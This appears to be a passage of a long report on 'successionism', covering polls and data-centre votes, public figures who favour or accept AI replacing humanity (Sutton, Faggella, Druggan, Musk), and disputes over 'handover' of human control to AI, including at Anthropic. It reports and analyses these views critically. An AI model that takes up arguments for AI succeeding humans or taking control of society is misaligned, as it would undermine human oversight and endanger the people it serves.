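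AI users may be in a similar position. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. These are only stated preferences, since nobody had to pay anything, and repeating the TikTok experiment with ChatGPT would give better evidence. Even that would not show what people think about replacement, because today's chatbots are not the successors that successionists have in mind.

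### Do people who use AI worry less?

Using AI does not appear to be a sign of approval, because frequent users have been more worried about it than people who never use it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Using AI may not have caused the worry. Young people were more worried than older people and also use AI more, so age could explain much of the gap. Frequent users in early 2023 were also unusual, and many had probably taken up AI tools because they already followed AI news.

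Recent polls that compare AI users with non-users tend to cover AI's general effects rather than extinction, and users are more positive about those effects. YouGov (2025) found that in June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, while 47% of all adults expected it to be bad. However, daily users in the Rutgers survey were almost as likely to be worried about AI as adults in general.

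The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 Americans conducted in June and July 2026. It compares people who had not used AI in the past month with light users and with heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Answer | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
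| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI than non-users, but they were nearly as keen on regulation and about as opposed to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Apparently a person can find AI useful, expect some good from it, and still want the government to restrain the companies that make it.

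Young people are one example. In December 2025, YouGov found that 51% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, used AI weekly, compared with 25% of baby boomers. Yet Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. They may feel that they have to use it to keep up, like the students on Instagram, or they may enjoy using it but worry about their careers.

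Avoiding AI is just as hard to interpret. King's College London (2026) reports that 42% of British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, mostly because of privacy and security. Sanders (2026) reports that American workers who don't use AI told Gallup they preferred to work without it, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about their data. A successionist could limit or avoid AI for any of these reasons.

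### Votes against data centres

A local ballot lets people escape the trap, at least within their own town, because the result binds everyone. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in five communities there, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres outright, and four more communities banned those that use over 25 megawatts.

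These votes are better evidence of sincerity than a poll answer, because voters could be giving up the jobs, investment and property tax revenue that Trapnell notes data centres can bring. Opposing data centres also helped candidates. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

But the voters' reasons had little to do with the fate of humanity. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. In Texas, a tax break for data centres costs close to $3.3 billion by one estimate. A local organiser there says in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot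 Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) that rural voters resented officials who gave billions to data centres while closing schools.

Many of these voters might have rejected a chemical works of the same size. Farid, who would accept replacement by wise and happy machines, also pays an electricity bill and might well have voted for a ban. A ban in one town doesn't stop anyone from building AI, since the company can try the next county. The results show that people who complain about the AI industry often mean it, but the votes were not about replacement.

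People have so far done less about the larger danger. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. The polls showed that few voters who think extinction from AI is likely treat AI as a top issue. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Opinion on data centres fits this argument well. The Annenberg centre interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. It seems that people act against AI when it affects their bills and their neighbourhood, much as Barnett would expect, and replacement has not yet done so.

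## Who has openly favoured replacement, and how were they received?

Since 1989, about a dozen well-known people have said in public that replacement would be good or acceptable, or have made remarks that others took that way. Most were professors, company founders or billionaires, and they suffered little beyond hostile articles. The only one who appears to have lost a job over it was Michael Druggan, who left Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2025.

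Some people only predicted that machines would take over, as Marta did, or said that nobody could prevent it, as Owen did. Others said that it would be acceptable, as Farid did, or good, as Greta did. Critics often quote all of them as if they had said it would be good.

### Early advocates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the clearest early case. In a 1989 article, he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has reached its last century and suggests ways to help bring this about, so he evidently thought it a good outcome. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a hostile survey of people with such views, he expected machines to be able to design and build themselves soon, without human help. He called them "the children of our minds".

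Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in a 1994 essay for Scientific American that robots would inherit the Earth, but said they would be our children. His tone suggests he found this acceptable. He also expected people to replace parts of their own bodies and brains, so he may have had in mind something closer to Torres's posthumans than to separate machines.

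The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". That sentence alone is only a forecast, but if a writer called Lê is right, Land also thinks replacement would be good. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2026), a website critical of the idea that machines think like people, Lê describes this vision as joyous for Land and says that humans can contribute to it only by getting out of the way.

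In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war that would kill billions, fought between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. He leaned towards the builders, with misgivings. He must have thought the machines were worth risking the end of humanity, though he hardly looked forward to the war.

### Larry Page's argument with Elon Musk

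Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person whom others describe as a successionist. The evidence is an argument he had with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

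If Page said this, he thought the rise of digital minds would be good. But the wording is Tegmark's summary of an argument at a party. Critics often print it as a quotation from Page, who does not seem to have given his own account in public. The summary also does not include a wish for humans to disappear, and a person could want digital minds to be free and expect humans to live happily alongside them. Truthdig's survey connects Page's reported view to human replacement by adding a forecast that the machines would push humans aside, which Page may not have shared. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, is more careful and writes only that Page "may be" a proponent.

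The quarrel mattered because Musk went on to co-found OpenAI in 2015. Teslo writes that he first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism. *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, dates his alarm to 2012, when he told Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars.

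### Richard Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist to have repeatedly argued for AI succession under his own name. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2023 talk, he said succession to AI was inevitable, that the machines might "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. He told Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", since human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

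Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, told the same reporter that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime. When the reporter asked what exactly he would outlaw, Bengio named only efforts to build AI systems that could overpower us and would have their own self-interest by design. So he apparently did not want to punish people for the opinion itself.

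Sutton gave his argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025.

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Together, these steps support Owen's claim that nobody can stop it. Patel accepted all of them. The fourth seems the weakest, because the cleverest people do not generally run countries, although an intelligence gap like that between humans and chimpanzees would presumably matter more. The conclusion is also broader than the label "AI succession" suggests, since Sutton said power would pass to AI or to humans augmented by it.

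Sutton then told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad, but encouraged people to think positively about it. He argued that humans and other living things copy themselves without understanding how their own minds work, while people will understand the minds they design and so be able to change them. He ranks this shift from copying to design with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and thinks we should be proud of causing it. He said it is "our choice" whether we see the machines as our offspring or are horrified by them.

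Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about giving them power. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his fourth step, because if the most intelligent beings gain power whatever anyone else does, people who don't want to be succeeded can't opt out.

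The following month, Sutton told The Wall Street Journal that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end would be OK. That is close to Farid's position. Sutton (2026) is warmer in *The future of AI*, his abstract for a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles. He suggests that AI is the universe's inevitable next big step, and that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

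Sutton has made all four claims over three years. But the inference in the abstract is poor, because inevitability is no reason to embrace succession, which could still be a disaster. His separate view that designed minds are a great advance for the universe would justify the pride, but he has said much less in defence of it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another leading AI researcher, has made a milder statement. He expects that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" in the long run, but says this is okay because there is beauty in being a tiny part of a universe that is growing more complex. He does not advise hastening this outcome.

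### The effective accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its best-known thinker is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". When asked in December 2022 whether the consciousness e/acc hoped to preserve had to be human, Verdon said that it did not, and that he was personally working on moving "the light of consciousness to inorganic matter". In a 2023 podcast, he compared loyalty to humanity with loyalty to a family, tribe or nation. He thought humans were badly adapted to life on other planets, so some other form of life would have to go to the stars.

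Verdon therefore predicted that something else would succeed us, and he seems to have found this at least acceptable. Others in the movement rejected the idea. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots and that more technology would bring more humans as well as more AIs. The investor Marc Andreessen called the "techno-capital machine" perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". In one issue of its newsletter, the movement answered "No" when asked whether it wanted to get rid of humans, and added that "we love humans". In another, it said it was not human-centric, because consciousness is good wherever it flourishes.

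According to Truthdig, the denials might just be marketing. That is possible, since an investor has more to lose than an anonymous poster by seeming to want humanity gone. But Tan and Verdon could sincerely disagree, as members of a loose movement can. Even the two newsletter issues are consistent with each other, because someone can love humans, want them to flourish, and think that conscious machines would be just as valuable.

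### Daniel Faggella and the worthy successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has done the most to give the view a name and a regular audience. He argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". In June 2025, he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco for about 100 guests, according to a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. He told Wired that the event was about a "posthuman transition" and not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

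Faggella argues that it would be good for a worthy AI to take charge and that people should try to build one. It is less clear that he wants humans gone. *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism on the forum LessWrong, separates the view that humans should not steer the future from the view that the future would be fine without any human experience in it. Faggella's definition fits the first view, which is closer to handover. One commenter on the critique objected that Faggella's project questions whether humans need to be in charge without assuming that AIs will take their place. Faggella was blunter with The Wall Street Journal, saying that moral value would not belong to "opposable thumbs" (expletive omitted) for the rest of time.

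Faggella's interview series has attracted guests with considerable reputations to lose. Sutton appeared in the second episode. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella talked to Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design. The title presents Rees as a successionist if the machines are conscious, although Faggella presumably chose the wording. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, also took part, speaking only in a personal capacity. Judging by the title of his episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he sees the successor as a whole civilisation rather than a single machine.

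Appearing on Faggella's programme or at his events is weak evidence of support for replacement, because a guest may come to argue with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with the former congressman Brad Carson telling one of Faggella's invited audiences that he wants AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

### Peter Thiel's hesitation

Also in June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the investor Peter Thiel. After describing people who hoped that AI would produce a successor species or merge minds with machines, Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. The Nation (2025) records that Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and complained that there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat remarked on how long Thiel was taking, then asked directly whether the human race should survive.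 Thiel said yes.

Many people took Thiel's pause as a confession. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* described him as weighing the "intellectual merits of human extinction" and concluded that he loves ideas more than people. Nobody can tell that from a pause. Douthat had just been talking about merging with machines, and someone who hopes for radically enhanced descendants might reasonably wonder whether those descendants count as "the human race". Thiel's words support none of the four claims, and his eventual answer was against replacement.

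Still, the coverage focused on Thiel's hesitation. Complex's headline, *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*, omits that he answered "yes". Anyone thinking of discussing the subject honestly, with the qualifications it needs, could see that a famous man had made headlines for pausing a few seconds.

### Michael Druggan's departure from xAI

Druggan, a Carnegie Mellon graduate, worked at xAI and belonged to what he called the "worthy successor" movement. Online, he imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as a person. He argued that it would be "extremely selfish" of him to prevent such an AI from existing, even if it threatened him and the people he loved most. When another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest), in a post he later deleted.

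In July 2025, Druggan announced that he had left xAI because of his posts about "AI philosophy". TechIssuesToday reported that he was dismissed. He later wrote that nobody in the movement was anti-human and that beings other than humans could matter morally. He still thought that creating superintelligence was worth the risk.

He claimed that replacement would be good if the successor mattered enough. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. With a factor of 10^100, even a one in a trillion trillion chance that such an AI would come to exist would outweigh every human life in a simple expected-value calculation. Most people who saw the posts were probably more interested in his reply about the child than in the arithmetic.

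It is hard to tell which part of this lost him the job. It may have been the opinion itself, since Musk had written in late 2023 that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists", and considered himself one of the humanists. The insult to a parent might have been enough at any company. The timing was also bad, because xAI had just apologised at length for violent and antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok.

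Another xAI employee, Benjamin De Kraker, had resigned in February 2025 after the company told him to delete a post that ranked AI models for coding and included the unreleased Grok 3. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* reports that Musk had already acknowledged the model in public. If xAI would part with someone over that, Druggan's departure is weaker evidence of how employers in general treat successionists.

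Musk had promised in August 2023 to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer treated them unfairly for posting on his platform.

### The biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup. Musk first applied the word to people in 2014, when he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was increasingly probable. In April 2025, he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be true, without saying whether he hoped it was.

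Davis built *The Silicon Man*, published in March 2026, around these two posts. She thinks Musk had given up, and that he was right to. She argues that humans probably can't ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of. Owen makes the same claim, but Davis also finds wonder in it. She writes that people often act as bootloaders for other people, and gives the example of immigrants arriving at Ellis Island. Teslo quotes her as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and considers the essay the best account of the impulse to welcome our own end. Davis seems to think that replacement would be good, or at least could be, because she finds a purpose in it rather than merely accepting it.

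On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post got 5.6 million views and about 20,000 likes, according to Torres. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and said the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and burned it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Musk's company, said Musk had claimed we were building a successor species.

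On Teslo's slightly weaker reading, Musk has come to accept replacement, which would make him more like Farid. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026), he had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety.

Musk's post is about what superintelligence does, not what happens to people. Davis notes that a bootloader isn't necessarily deleted once it has finished. Musk said more in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation, he said that the threat to human existence remained, but that no individual could halt the race, so he preferred taking part to watching. He did not think humans could keep control of vastly more intelligent machines. He expected such machines to treat people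 like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance without trying to rule them. He wanted AI to be curious and seek the truth so that it would find human civilisation worth keeping.

Musk clearly believes that nobody can stop superintelligence from taking over, and that some versions of this would be a success. He seems to hope that humans will survive. Whether this makes him a successionist depends on whether humans would still matter if they lived like chimpanzees in a reserve. They would be alive and perhaps happy, but they would have no say in what happens outside the reserve or where its boundaries are.

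### Who pays for speaking openly?

The table compares people whose position at the time, and whose treatment afterwards, are reasonably clear.

| Speaker | Position | Strongest claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Academic | Good | Still at Carnegie Mellon decades later |
| Sutton | Professor and co-founder of an AI laboratory | Good | A major prize, keynote invitations, hostile articles |
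| Faggella | Entrepreneur | Good, if the AI is worthy | Prominent guests, mockery |
| Davis | Essayist | Probably good | Critical replies |
| Musk | Head of xAI | Unstoppable, perhaps good | Hostile replies |
| Druggan | Employee of xAI | Good, if the AI matters enough | Left his job because of his posts |

Sutton is the strongest counterexample to the idea that openly favouring replacement ruins people. He received the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, in 2025, well after he had told audiences not to resist succession. The prize was for his work on reinforcement learning, not his views about humanity, but the judges did not hold those views against him. He also continued to be invited to speak. He gave his first large public talk after the award, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), at a conference in Edmonton. That September, he gave a keynote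 at the opening of a technology conference in Shanghai, where he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that people who benefited from it were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The Los Angeles event in February 2026 also featured winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal.

The press was harsher than the profession. In the Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton appeared, David Price called people like Sutton "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore, in an article about the essay, described a "technological misanthropy". In his headline he accuses top industry figures of *secretly* hoping for humanity's end, which doesn't fit Sutton, who had spoken to a national newspaper under his own name. Landymore concedes that Sutton doesn't make decisions at any big technology company. Futurism treated Faggella's symposium as a largely fantastical exercise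 at a lavish party. The coverage doesn't seem to have harmed either man, and Faggella may well have welcomed the publicity.

The sharpest contrast in reception was at xAI, where an employee left in July 2025 over posts in favour of a worthy successor to humanity. Fifteen months later, the head of the company wrote a post that many readers took to express the same view, and nobody could dismiss him for it. Even if those readers were wrong, an employee who had written the same sentence would have had good reason to worry about their job.

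People who openly favour replacement therefore probably suffer for it mainly when they have an employer to please, but the evidence is thin. Druggan is only one case, his tone was unusually provocative, and his employer was unusually strict. A better test would be to find employees at several companies who had expressed such views politely and check what happened to them.

The list is also biased. People who expected to suffer for speaking may have said nothing, so the list will include too many who were safe and make speaking look less risky than it is. Smaller penalties, such as rejecting a job candidate over a podcast, also go unrecorded.

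### Have open statements become more common?

In the 36 years from 1989 to the end of 2024, at least nine dated public statements came reasonably close to accepting or welcoming replacement: one each from Moravec, Minsky, Land and de Garis, one in Shiller's 2017 paper, and two each from Verdon and Sutton. At least seven more followed in the 17 months from June 2025 to October 2026: one each from Faggella, Druggan, Davis and Musk, and three from Sutton.

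The comparison exaggerates the change, because old statements are harder to find and people now talk far more about every aspect of AI. Three of the seven recent statements came from Sutton, who had been saying much the same since 2023, and people disagree about what Musk's post meant. Only Druggan and Davis are clearly new advocates, and neither was famous.

Attention has grown much faster. In October 2025, Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* brought extracts from Price's essay to programmers, and Kulveit published his critique. In May 2026, Vox called for a new humanism to defeat the successionists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, and an online panic followed. When Musk posted about bootloaders a few weeks later, his audience was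 ready to be horrified. His more resigned post of April 2025 might have caused as much trouble if he had published it at that point instead.

Critics have also widened the list of people said to favour replacement. Truthdig's survey includes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today". Ord is describing changed humans, and he has spent much of his career trying to prevent extinction. In October 2026, Scott Alexander wrote to the psychologist Steven Pinker that a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Some readers took this as a preference for human disempowerment, and Torres classes Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. But Alexander recommended giving scientists time to align AI before building it. Counting people like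 him would make open support for replacement seem to have risen sharply, when much of the increase was in talk about handover.

Critics of successionists think there are few of them. *Alignment and succession* describes them as few but growing in influence, and Teslo also thinks they are few. But some commenters on *Alignment and succession* were quite relaxed about the idea of replacement. One felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Another imagined a time when people might prefer a compassionate, poetic AI to any children they could have, and let it carry on as their descendant.

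Open statements probably became somewhat more common in 2025 and 2026, and they certainly became easier to notice. The change was mostly among people who have no boss. After Druggan left xAI, no statement on the list came from an ordinary employee of an AI company.

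## How common is the view in private among people who build AI?

Writers and journalists have heard some people who work in AI say in private that they would accept human extinction. The witnesses who comment on numbers think this group is small. Far more people in the industry seem to expect AI to take control of society, and some of them think it should, but that is different from accepting extinction. Nobody has measured the size of either group.

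### Remarks about extinction

In May 2026, Sigal Samuel reported in Vox on a symposium in New York, which she attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. A researcher at an AI company there said they accepted human extinction. Anonymity probably made this easier to say, since Druggan had left xAI the year before because of what he posted under his own name. But it also prevents anyone else from asking the researcher what would have to replace humanity, or whether anyone could be killed in the process. The remark supports Farid's claim that replacement would be acceptable, but it doesn't show that the researcher hopes for it, as Greta does.

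When Teslo wrote her essay in November 2026, she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. This is almost exactly Farid's position. People who don't know a writer is listening have less reason to perform, though some say shocking things to their friends just to see how they react. Teslo doesn't say where the people she overheard worked, and many people in San Francisco talk about AI without building it. She thinks most people there want humanity to survive.

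Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, described a stronger view to The Wall Street Journal in October 2025. He said that many AI researchers complain that people are too committed to the human species. In his summary, quoted by Landymore, the researchers think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI "when clearly what we should do is get out of the way". That sounds like Greta's view, but the words are Lanier's, and he may have been mocking the researchers. "Get out of the way" could also mean giving up control rather than dying out.

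Lanier added that the people who believe this are few but hold "stations of great influence". If he is right, the share of AI workers who favour replacement may not matter much, because a founder who decides what to build has more influence than many engineers combined who don't make that decision.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has reported from inside San Francisco's AI scene, describes a mixture of motives among the people building AI in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, an interview recorded in June 2026. Some believe they are making humanity's worthy successor. Others are sincerely optimistic about what AI will do for people, think that nobody can stop the technology, or fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". Someone who joins an AI company out of fear of poverty need not have any view on whether AI should replace humans.

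### Why a few remarks can't give a percentage

Suppose only 1% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction, and all of them say so freely. A newcomer who talked to 200 people in the industry would meet two of them on average and have an 87% chance of meeting at least one. She would probably remember those conversations far better than the rest.

Many people can also report the same remark. If someone who works in AI tells ten people at a party that it would be fine for humans to die out, all ten can truthfully report having heard someone in AI say so. Lanier, Samuel, Sun and Teslo may have met some of the same people, or people from the same few circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate samples would be. A single outspoken person can have a similar effect online. David Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal essay, first came across such views in a retweeted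 post by Sutton, as Slashdot notes.

A full room is also weak evidence that the view is common. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take one of its surveys, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One per cent of them would be 200 people, twice as many as attended Faggella's symposium in San Francisco. Organisers who invite people interested in a worthy successor could therefore fill a hall with supporters even if 99% of the profession disagreed.

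All of this makes the view look more common than it is. Fear of an employer makes it look less common, because nobody can tell stories about a successionist who never mentions the subject. Nobody knows how strong each effect is, so the stories can't be turned into a percentage. A claim circulates online that 5% to 10% of people in AI development would find it acceptable for AI to supplant humanity. That may be right, but it is a guess, and the stories would fit 1% about as well.

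### Ball's "silent consensus"

People in AI talk about handover much more often, and it became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a lecture at Harvard that October in which he described the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace human control. He said researchers largely agree that AI will become more capable than humans and so better suited to running companies and governments.

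Ball told the audience that he despised this consensus. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued that people who hold it have misjudged the pace of change. He said that five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to put far more people out of work than it has. But he conceded that he could be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, many principles of liberalism might have to go.

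A month later, Ball told the news site Axios that this was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that people don't always think a handover is good, but that "some people do" (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). His earlier claim was about the industry, whereas AI safety circles include many people who have never worked for an AI company.

A silent consensus is hard to check because anyone who believes in it can dismiss a denial as concealment. But at least some prominent researchers dissent. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants humans to keep control, using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, though he thinks we will fail to on our current path.

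Mowshowitz also quotes an employee of OpenAI, Ball's own company, who posts as "roon". Roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up hastening the machine future whatever their original goals were. This is much like Owen's belief that nobody can stop the handover. Teslo has said that some people who build AI would like an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own, which makes them unlikely to be secret successionists.

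### Alexander's defence of handover

Scott Alexander has defended handover openly. In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", he separates it from successionism, which he defines as the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even if that means trampling on human interests. He says almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this view plausible, according to Parekh.

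He describes several versions of handover, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Teslo understands him to prefer the one called "God", in which a fully aligned AI arranges the world as it sees fit. She doubts anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned.

His distinction is useful. Suppose an AI were wise, conscious and happy, but had no interest in keeping humans alive. A handoverist might put some AIs in charge, but should refuse to give this one power, because the purpose of a handover is to look after people. A successionist might gladly give it power, and would accept the end of humanity as a worthwhile sacrifice.

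However, Alexander's definition of successionism doesn't clearly cover Shiller's version, in which nobody is forced and humanity dwindles by choice. So even if almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism as Alexander defines it, some of them might accept a peaceful replacement.

Alexander may be one of them. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he wrote that maybe the future should be human "and maybe it shouldn't". He added that the kind of AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to won't appear by default. That is close to conditional successionism, but he reached it by a different argument from the one he now makes for handover in his October essay. Someone could agree with all of that essay and still find the end of humanity unbearable.

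### The dispute over Anthropic

In November, the argument came to centre on Anthropic. On the 16th, days before the company's shares went on sale to the public, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that everyone thinking about AI should become familiar with the term "handoverism". Two executives at rival companies attacked handover without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

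On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases people should do so, provided it is safe, rather than struggle to stay in charge. Her sources were unnamed people "familiar with internal discussions". A consensus among "some employees" could mean five people or five hundred.

People who hold this view often compare it to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show that cars drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They would apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, and some think it would be unethical to refuse to hand over control once AI does these things better than people. The argument depends entirely on benefits to humans, so it gives no reason to let AI replace the humans who benefit.

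Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation and doubts that the company fully approved it. The phrase doesn't clearly describe human replacement, since a utopia presumably has people in it and a god in a box is at least partly under someone's control.

Amodei has supported letting AI make some decisions. In February 2026, he told The New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He has also said that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to the humans working on them, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he has said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

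An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude, its AI, not to undermine human oversight. How the company trains Claude now doesn't show what its employees expect or want to happen later, because someone could insist on obedient AI today so that people can decide safely when to trust it with more.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

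The distinction is reasonable, but it could stop holding if AI takes on enough tasks. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described, as a possibility rather than a plan, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to their own judgements of what to reward in humans. He suggested that those judgements could derive from human values. Even then, the systems would be doing much of what a government does.

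Readers of these statements disagree about whether Amodei is sincere. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public remarks. Williams doesn't believe it, and says it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, one of the company's co-founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But Brown's remark, like Marta's prediction, doesn't show that he wants what he expects. And Williams suspects Amodei of hiding support for handover, not a wish for humans to die out.

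These views are easily confused. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes getting the same feeling from Musk's post about the biological bootloader, Alexander's essay, Amodei's essay and the old slide. That is understandable, since people seem to lose their place in all four. But Musk was writing about spreading superintelligence to the stars, while Amodei was writing about how people might live once AI did most of the work.

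### Commercial reasons to accuse and deny

OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, and both gain if customers and politicians see it as the company that wants machines in charge. The timing made the charge more damaging. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares dipped below their first-day price on the day of the dispute. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" in the original report mostly meant OpenAI.

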